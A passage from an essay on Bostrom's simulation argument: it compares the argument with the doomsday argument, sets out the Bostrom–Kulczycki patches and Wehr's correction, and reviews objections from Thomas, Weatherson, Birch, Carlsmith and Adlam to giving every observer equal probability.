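The condition about further information might not hold. If simulators preferred to simulate interesting lives, for instance, a dull life would be some evidence that you are not simulated. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, reports Bostrom's reply that such considerations are weak and speculative, and adds that a simulation of a whole world would include dull people as well as interesting ones.

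### Comparison with the doomsday argument

Bostrom says the bland principle is much weaker than the doomsday argument's premise, the self-sampling assumption, because the bland principle no longer applies once you know which century you live in, while the self-sampling assumption still does. You can therefore accept the bland principle and reject the self-sampling assumption. *The doomsday simulation argument* also calls Bostrom's principle the weaker of the two, though it rejects the conclusions of both arguments.

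Philosophers disagree about whether the doomsday argument or the simulation argument is better. Peter Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, grants that the two have a similar structure but holds that, because of their differences, the simulation argument succeeds and the doomsday argument fails. Richmond (2017), in *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments*, favors the doomsday argument on probabilistic, epistemic and metaphysical grounds. He constructs arguments against our being simulated that need no principle of indifference, but thinks we can reasonably decline to accept either of the original arguments.

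How the two arguments rank depends partly on which kind of premise you find more doubtful. The simulation argument uses a weaker indifference principle, but it also assumes that programs can be conscious and that planet-sized computers can be built. The doomsday argument needs only a succession of human births, which certainly happen, but its indifference principle has to cover people you know you are not.

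### A mistake in the formula

Bostrom's formula uses the same H for civilisations that run simulations and those that don't. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, showed that the argument can fail if the civilisations that don't run simulations are far more populous.

Suppose there are only two civilisations. One has 1,000 trillion people and never becomes posthuman. The other becomes posthuman after 100 billion people and runs 1,000 simulations of its history, which contain 100 trillion people in total. With f<sub>P</sub> = 1/2, f<sub>I</sub> = 1 and N<sub>I</sub> = 1,000, the formula gives a simulated fraction of 500/501, or 99.8%. But a direct count gives 100 trillion simulated people out of about 1,100 trillion, or 9%. All three alternatives are false here, since half of the civilisations become posthuman, all of those run simulations, and most people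 are unsimulated.

The first patch adds the assumption that civilisations which never run many simulations are not astronomically more populous than those that do. Bostrom and Kulczycki suggest a factor of a million as the limit. If simulating civilisations typically have 100 billion people before their posthuman stage, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion people to exceed that limit. A steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to produce that many. They think most species like ours would die out or become posthuman well before then.

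Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found that Bostrom and Kulczycki's proof of this patch used a different and usually stronger assumption than the one they stated. A numerical example shows the effect of correcting it. If 1% of civilisations become posthuman and 1% of those run many simulations, there are 9,999 other civilisations for every simulating one. If each of these is a million times as populous as the simulating one, there are about 10 billion unsimulated people for every person in the simulating civilisation's real history. For 99% of all people to be simulated, that civilisation must run about a trillion simulations.

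A planet-sized computer running a million simulations a second could run a trillion ancestor-simulations in about twelve days, so the correction does not make the argument physically implausible. But it weakens the second alternative, which now requires only that almost no posthuman civilisations run as many as a trillion. A civilisation that ran a billion and then lost interest would count in its favour. Wehr suspects that this weaker version is true, in which case the three-way conclusion tells us very little.

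The second patch uses what we know about our place in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki define a person's "computer age birth rank" by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor, with rank 1 for the person born closest to it. A civilisation contains at most one person of any given rank, so a huge population no longer gives it extra weight. If both civilisations in the example invented such a processor, they contain two unsimulated people of your rank, and the simulations contain 1,000. The fraction of people like you who are simulated is then 1,000/1,002, or 99.8% again.

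The patch uses your birth rank to exclude people who differ from you, whereas the doomsday argument includes those people and treats your rank as evidence about how many of them there are. Bostrom and Kulczycki remark that the doomsday argument, if it were sound, would support their conclusion in a third way, though they prefer not to rely on it. If the reference class includes posthumans, the argument counts against a large posthuman population, which supports the first alternative. If the class excludes them, the argument implies that histories with vastly more people before the posthuman stage than have lived so far are rare, and those are the histories that caused the problem.

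### What follows for extinction and posthuman futures

The simulation argument concludes only that at least one of the three alternatives is true, as Bostrom repeats in *The Simulation Argument* (2009). It does not by itself show that humanity is doomed or that we are simulated. But you cannot consistently expect posthuman civilisations to be fairly common, expect a fair share of them to run huge numbers of ancestor-simulations, and be confident that almost nobody is simulated. If you have both expectations and also accept the bland principle, you cannot consistently be confident that you are unsimulated.

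For example, suppose you give a credence of 5% to the first alternative and 10% to the second. You must then give at least 85% to the third. If the third means that at least 99% of people like you are simulated, your credence that you are simulated should be at least 84%. To lower it, you would have to become more pessimistic about humanity's survival or more confident that posthumans will have no interest in running ancestor-simulations.

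If the first alternative is true, humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, unless we have some reason to think we are an exception. Extinction need not be imminent, because humanity could remain near its current level of technology for a very long time before dying out, or technological civilisation could collapse and leave primitive societies that survive indefinitely. Bostrom thinks the most natural explanation is that some powerful and dangerous technology would destroy us before we became posthuman.

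The second alternative requires advanced civilisations to be remarkably alike. They might all decide that ancestor-simulations are immoral because of the suffering in them, but they would also have to enforce a ban, since a few rich enthusiasts could run an enormous number. Otherwise, nearly all posthumans would have to lose the desire to run ancestor-simulations, perhaps because they would learn nothing scientifically useful from them and have more efficient ways to enjoy themselves.

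If the third alternative is true, Bostrom thinks we should carry on much as before, since studying the world we see is still the best guide to what will happen in it. But if a simulated civilisation became posthuman, it could run simulations of its own, and the original simulators' computers would have to run all of them. If that took too much computing power, the simulators might end our simulation just as we were about to become posthuman. Bostrom says we may hope that the third alternative is true, because it makes the first less likely, but that the second would be a better hope if simulators tend to end simulations at that point.

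Bostrom suggested in 2003 that we divide our credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, puts Bostrom's later credence that we are simulated at about 20%.

### Thomas's argument from expected ratios

Thomas argues that considerations like Bostrom's support a much higher figure. He first points out that it is hard to use them to show that most people are simulated, because if we are simulated, we have never observed the unsimulated world and know little about how many people live there or what they do with their computers. Our evidence about technology and human motives is informative about that world only if we are unsimulated, so Thomas begins by supposing that we are.

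He considers only people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. His result is that, if the bland principle holds and you have no other relevant evidence, then

odds that you are simulated ≥ expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, supposing that you are unsimulated

In his example, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

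Your odds of being simulated should also be 10 to 1. If "many simulations, and I am unsimulated" has a weight of 1, then "no simulations, and I am unsimulated" has a weight of 9, because it is nine times as probable. "Many simulations, and I am simulated" has a weight of 100, because by the bland principle it is 100 times as probable as the first possibility. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, a credence of about 91%.

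A small chance of an enormous number of simulations can therefore make the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people large. If you are unsimulated and there is a one-in-a-million chance of a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one, the expected ratio is 1,000.

The result depends on treating the 10% in the example as a probability *given that you are unsimulated*. If 10% were instead your overall credence that there are many simulations, the bland principle would give you a credence of only 9.9% that you are simulated. Both calculations are coherent, but they rest on different views about which probability our evidence about computers and posthuman motives should determine. Thomas's choice has the same effect in this example as starting with a 10% credence in many simulations and then applying the self-indication assumption, so a reader who sided against the presumptuous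 philosopher may be suspicious of it.

Thomas himself worries more about the condition that you have no other relevant evidence. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is vast, old and mostly lifeless. Few simulated worlds would really be like that, because it takes less computing power to simulate a small inhabited region and make it look as if it had such surroundings. If we do know this about our universe, we have strong evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas tentatively replies that we may know only how the universe *appears*, but he admits that he has no compelling argument for this.

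### Would running simulations show that we are in one?

Bostrom claims that if we ever ran ancestor-simulations, we would have to conclude that we are simulated, because running them would be strong evidence against the first two alternatives and so leave only the third. Thomas denies that running them must even raise the odds that we are simulated. By Bayes' rule, it raises those odds only if simulated people are more likely than unsimulated people to find simulations running in their world.

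In one of his examples, an unsimulated world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, about 99% contain no simulations, and all of those are simulated. If you knew this, and all the worlds had equal populations, your odds of being simulated would be 10,100 to 1. If you then discovered simulations in your own world, you could be in only 101 of the worlds, and the odds would *fall* to 100 to 1.

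Bostrom's claim is easier to defend if you start out unsure whether anyone runs simulations. If you give a credence of one half each to the arrangement above and to a single unsimulated world, your odds of being simulated are about even. Discovering that simulations exist raises those odds to 100 to 1, because it rules out the single unsimulated world.

But if simulators always end their simulations before the people inside can run any of their own, the same discovery would prove that you are not simulated. Bostrom's point about the computing power needed to simulate a posthuman civilisation is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

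## Objections to giving observers equal probability

Bostrom's analogy with DNA suggests a general rule behind the bland principle. If a fraction x of people like you have some property, and you don't know whether you have it, your credence that you do should be x. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, shows that this rule contradicts itself unless it is restricted to certain properties.

### Sumans

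Weatherson imagines a rational person called Rat, who stubs her toe while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking vodka, rocking in her chair and thinking about the simulation argument. Probably no other human has had quite that experience. Weatherson then defines a "suman" as either a human who has had the experience or a simulated person who hasn't.

Suppose Rat knows that more than 90% of people like her are simulated, and that she has stubbed her toe in circumstances hardly anyone else has experienced. Simulated people who have not had this experience are sumans, so nearly all simulated people are sumans, and at least 85% of all people are. Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman either. If she applies the indifference rule to both properties, her credence is above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a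 suman, so it must be above 0.75 that she is both. But no simulated suman has had the experience. Rat's credence that she had it is therefore below 0.25, although she knows that she did.

Rat might refuse to apply the rule to "suman" because she knows that if she is a suman, she is one of the human ones. Weatherson replies that the same reasoning would stop her applying it to "simulated", because she also knows that if she is simulated, she is one of the simulated people who have had the experience. The problem resembles Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented colour word that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Logical form alone does not distinguish the invented word from the ordinary one.

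In his 2005 reply, Bostrom says that the principle gives a conditional credence that you hold before adding your other evidence. This removes the contradiction, because Rat can begin with a credence of about 90% in each property and then take account of her sore toe. Given the sore toe, she is a suman only if she is human, so if her credence that she is simulated stays at 90%, her credence that she is a suman falls to 10%.

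Weatherson had considered this reading and found the starting credences reasonable, but he doubts that Rat's credence in being simulated should stay at 90% after she takes ordinary evidence into account. She has no reason to think that her experience is likelier for humans than for simulated people, but that doesn't give her a reason to think it equally likely for both. She could reason the same way about sumans and non-sumans, and she would then keep her credence in being a suman at 90% instead.

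The two policies differ, however, if Rat considers every experience she might have. Suppose she plans to define a new "suman" for whichever rare experience comes next, and to keep her credence in it at 90%. She then knows that she will end up 90% confident that she is human, whatever she experiences. This conflicts with her present credence of 10%, because a coherent person's present credence is an average of the credences she expects to have after learning more. Keeping her credence in "simulated" at 90% causes no such conflict.

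Keeping the probability of "suman" at 90% after a given experience would require humans to be 81 times as likely as simulated people to have that experience. This cannot be true of every experience, because the probabilities for each group add up to 1. Bostrom therefore has a principled reason to treat the two properties differently. The argument shows that evidence of this kind cannot all favour Rat being human, but it does not show that her particular evidence is neutral. It also assumes that humans and simulated people can have the same evidence.

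### Real and simulated daggers

Weatherson questions that assumption too. On externalist theories, your evidence depends partly on the world around you, not only on how things seem. Seeing a dagger then gives you different evidence from a simulated person's experience of a simulated dagger, even if the two feel exactly alike. If you are human, your evidence might include the fact that you have real hands, which rules out your being simulated. Weatherson adds a version in which your evidence depends only on your body. If your evidence consists of stimulation of your eyes, a simulated person cannot share it, because he has no eyes.

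One might object that a simulated person would be just as sure that he has hands. Weatherson (2004), in *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, replies that a person in one situation may be unable to tell it from another, even though a person in the other situation can tell the difference. Someone who has drunk four martinis may not notice that he is less steady than he was after two, but after two he may still have been able to tell that he could walk down the steps. Similarly, a simulated person might be unable to discover that he is simulated, while a human can simply see that he is not.

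Bostrom replies with an analogy to a hall of mirrors. Suppose you know that most of the apparent daggers in the hall are reflections. Even if seeing a real dagger would give you different evidence from seeing a reflection, you should not be confident that the one in front of you is real, because knowing how common the reflections are gives you reason to doubt what you seem to see.

This seems right about the hall, so an externalist has to explain why learning that most people like you are simulated would not have the same effect. Weatherson could say that the visitor has specific grounds for distrusting his eyes in that place, while we have no such grounds. But the supposed abundance of simulated people looks like such a ground. Weatherson raised externalism against Elga in 2005, but conceded that the objection is not devastating because it would beg the question against anyone who rejects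 externalism.

The doomsday argument is untouched by this dispute, since it starts from a birth rank you already know.

### Trusting computers but not hands

Suppose Bostrom is right that we can't simply see that we are human. He still needs evidence about what planet-sized computers could do, and we got that evidence by looking at the same world. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

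- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computing.
- We have no evidence that bears on whether we are simulated, such as evidence that we have real hands.
- Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computing.

Bostrom needs the first claim to show that one of his three alternatives is true, and the second claim to apply the bland indifference principle. He must therefore deny the third claim, even though that claim is very plausible.

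One reply is to rely on the computing evidence only if we are not simulated. Then either we are simulated, or the evidence is sound and one of Bostrom's three alternatives is true. Birch accepts that this is an interesting result but denies that we can use it to decide how confident to be that we are simulated. He changes the DNA example to show why. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry a certain sequence, but also learn that only non-carriers are reliably told the true figure. Unless you have reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to believe the 60% figure. If you do have such a reason, it is further evidence about whether you carry the sequence, so you shouldn't simply adopt 60% as your credence.

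One could also argue that a simulator's computer must be at least as powerful as any computer it simulates. Birch replies that the simulators could make us believe a powerful computer is possible without simulating one. They need only give someone the appropriate experiences, which takes far less computation, so the real laws of physics might still allow only a handful of simulations.

Birch allows that selective doubt can be reasonable in one kind of case. If a human and a simulated duplicate have exactly the same evidence, they live in the same world, and what the human has learned about its computers is true for both. Each can then be unsure which of the two he is without doubting those facts about computers. But posthumans are unlikely to reproduce any real person's experiences so exactly.

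Bostrom could rely on our evidence about computing if simulated people's evidence about it were generally as accurate as real people's. Birch sees no reason to expect this, since simulators could invent whatever physics they liked. But ancestor-simulations are meant to resemble the simulators' own past, and the easiest way to achieve that may be to copy their own physics. This gives some reason to trust the evidence, though it depends on guesses about posthuman motives.

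### The books on your shelf

Carlsmith has a related objection. Suppose you draw a map of the world as you ordinarily take it to be, starting with a person who sees the books on your shelf, then adding the Earth, its past and its future, including many ancestor-simulations. Historians of the far future will have lost the details of your bookshelf, so none of the simulated people on the map sees those books. You can therefore identify yourself as the unsimulated person you drew first.

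Suppose you wake in a white room with a number on your hand, and a sign says that there are nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, each with a randomly drawn number. Your number is no evidence of whether you are simulated, so a credence of about 90% that you are simulated seems right. Now suppose the sign says instead that the nine simulated people are squid and the unsimulated one is human. You look at your arms and conclude that you are unsimulated. Bostrom treats our differences from simulated people like the numbers, as no evidence of whether we are simulated, but Carlsmith argues that, on our ordinary picture of the world, they are more like the squid's tentacles.

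But Carlsmith doesn't think the bookshelf example is decisive. He imagines a scientist whose machine copies everything about her experience into nine simulated people except the random specks of light in her visual field. He thinks it would be silly for her to dismiss all worry about being simulated because she sees one speck. If an assistant then left a note saying that the machine now copied the specks too, she should not greatly change her mind about whether she is simulated.

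The version that Carlsmith thinks survives starts from your credences before you have observed anything. Some possible worlds have one real twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and exactly one person in them sees your books. That person could be in any of the ten histories. Nothing about the books makes them more likely to be in the real history than in any one of the simulated ones, so you should give the ten possibilities equal credence. Your observations fit all ten equally well, so your credences should remain equal after you make them.

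The ordinary map is only one of those ten possibilities, and you are simulated in the other nine. If your credence in the ordinary map is 5%, your credence in the other nine should total 45%. If it is 1%, the total should be 9%. You can also keep a low credence that you are simulated by giving very little credence to worlds with many simulations, which brings back Bostrom's choice among three alternatives.

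This explains why you may doubt your place in history while still using what you know about computers. You are comparing your ordinary picture with other complete pictures that fit your evidence, rather than keeping half of it and discarding the other half. However, Carlsmith's version divides credence among whole worlds, so it loses the bland principle's protection from Bertrand's paradox, and someone has to judge which worlds are alike enough to deserve equal credence.

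Carlsmith admits that the judgement can lead to strange conclusions. Even if a world government allowed only simulations of squid, you could imagine a world where another species simulates humans and misleads them into expecting to simulate squid. With enough simulated humans, that world could outweigh the ordinary one. If you also compare worlds with very different numbers of people, you may conclude that you are simulated even when all your evidence suggests that simulations are impossible. Carlsmith's more modest version avoids this by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of observers.

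### When nothing settled which observer you are

In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher Emily Adlam denies that rationality requires any particular credences, even for exact duplicates. Everyone discussed so far assumes that equal credence is right in that case.

Adlam distinguishes superficially self-locating uncertainty from pure self-locating uncertainty. Suppose you wake without an alarm and don't know the time. Your uncertainty is superficially self-locating, because a biological process determined when you woke, and different times correspond to different ways the world might have gone. A reasonable credence should reflect that process, for example by taking account of how long you usually sleep. Dr Evil's uncertainty is purely self-locating, because he and his duplicate exist in the same world and no process put "him" in one body rather than the other. This kind of uncertainty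 remains when all the physical facts are fixed.

Bets don't settle what credence to have in the pure case. Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert, in which five copies of you spend a year in comas. The experimenters randomly assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to her number. When the copies wake, each must bet on which number she has before learning how heavy she is. They should all bet on 1 if they want as many winners as possible, since two of them have that number, but on 10 if they care about one another in proportion to body mass.

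More generally, suppose the copies give the winnings of observer *i* a weight of c<sub>i</sub>. They will then bet as if

credence in being observer *i* = c<sub>i</sub> / (sum of all the weights)

Equal credences correspond to caring equally about everyone. Under pure uncertainty, choosing whom to care about completely determines the odds, whereas someone who has chosen a goal for bets on a die must still find out whether the die is loaded. Adlam therefore thinks that the bets only express goals, and that no goal of this kind is rationally required.

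Adlam uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that reasoning about truth justifies equal probabilities no better than reasoning about profit does. If someone drops a needle on a boarded floor, the chance that it crosses a crack depends on whether you spread your credence evenly over its angle or over the distance between its ends, measured across the boards. The way the person drops it can show which is right. Observers seem to divide naturally into individuals, as a die does into faces, but equal probabilities for the faces are still wrong if the die is loaded. For duplicates, no process exists that could favour dividing probability equally among observers over dividing it in proportion to their mass.

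If you lean towards believing that you are the original, the same reasoning would mislead your duplicate, but Adlam thinks this counts against your belief only if there is a uniquely rational credence. Adlam also rejects the argument that your credence in being simulated must approach certainty as the simulated fraction approaches 100%. If everyone like you is simulated, you can be certain that you are too, because every way of dividing your credence among them gives the same result. Once even one duplicate is unsimulated, the result depends on how you divide it.

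Bostrom's betting argument is weak if Adlam is right. If everyone bets on being simulated, almost everyone wins, but this matters only to someone who wants many winners. Adlam makes this point about Bostrom's prisoners and Leslie's emeralds, and it applies here too. Bostrom's DNA analogy is also in doubt, though Adlam does not discuss it. Inheritance determined whether you carry a sequence, so the fraction of people who carry it is evidence about the process that produced you. If no process assigned you to a real or a simulated body, the analogy does not support Bostrom's inference from the fraction of people who are simulated to the probability that you are.

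But pure uncertainty arises only among observers with exactly the same experiences, and most of Bostrom's simulated people don't share yours. Whether the person with your memories is simulated may then be an ordinary question about what the world is like. Adlam replies that the ratio of simulated to real people would then matter much less, because you could ask directly whether your experiences are compatible with being simulated. But if they are compatible with being either simulated or real, you still need a probability, and how often such experiences occur in simulations seems relevant. Carlsmith's version of the argument uses this frequency to set the probability, but it has to compare whole worlds to do so.

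Adlam's view also implies that if a trillion duplicates are simulated and one is not, you can rationally be almost certain that you are the unsimulated one. Carlsmith finds this sort of freedom silly, since it would also let someone in the white room be 99% sure of being the seventh simulated person. Adlam can explain this reaction as a habit carried over from cases where a process does settle the answer. That explanation may be correct, but few people would accept the freedom after thinking about the white room.

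### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson has a less radical objection to even splits. He thinks an indifference principle confuses *risk* with *uncertainty*, because it turns mere ignorance into a precise guide to action. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Someone wondering whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century faces uncertainty, because they have no good reason to give it any exact probability.

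He represents uncertainty by a range of credences. If you might be either of two duplicates, symmetry requires you to treat both possibilities alike, but you can do that without claiming to know the odds, by giving each a range from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of exactly 0.5.

Weatherson applies this to Elga's argument from the coin toss. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane knows nothing about the horses. Her credence that he rolled a 2 is 1/6. Then she hears that Mack has won. He rolled a 2 only if horse 2 won, and she has no exact credence in that, so she no longer has an exact credence that he rolled a 2. Weatherson thinks Al, on waking, may likewise lose his exact credence about the coin, because it now depends on whether he is Al.

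Cases with infinitely many duplicates give a further reason not to assign observers exactly equal probability. Dr Evil tells Morgan that he has made infinitely many copies of her and written a serial number, starting from 0, on each copy's left leg. He also wipes their memories every fifty years and records the number of wipes on the right leg. The question is whether Morgan's left number is at least as large as her right. If the left number is 57, only 58 right numbers make the answer yes and infinitely many make it no, so equal credence gives yes a probability of 0. If the right number is 68, only 68 left numbers make the answer no, so yes has a probability of 1. Morgan therefore knows that, whatever the numbers are, looking at her left leg would make her certain of no and looking at her right leg would make her certain of yes. Weatherson regards this as good evidence against Elga's rule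 but not a refutation, since a defender could give up a standard axiom about infinite sums of probabilities.

A wider range of credences weakens Bostrom's argument more. Suppose 99 of 100 duplicates are simulated, and your credence in being any one of the 100 may lie anywhere from half to double an equal share. Your credence that you are unsimulated is then between 0.5% and 2%, which is precise enough for Bostrom's argument. Only a very wide range would block his conclusion, and Weatherson's case against false precision does not by itself show that the range must be that wide.

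Adlam's and Weatherson's objections in these last two cases also bear on the doomsday argument. Adlam names it as one of the targets, since no process placed you at your birth rank rather than another. As with simulated people, humans of different ranks are not duplicates, so the uncertainty may not be pure. Weatherson's complaint was about duplicates, but it also seems to apply to a doomsayer who gives each rank a probability of exactly 1/N. If the probability of your rank could be anywhere from half to double 1/N on each total, the factor of 1,000 in favour of the smaller total becomes a range from 250 to 4,000, which still supports a gloomy forecast. But someone who has always known roughly when they were born never had to divide their credence among the ranks, so it is harder to say why even these approximate limits should apply.
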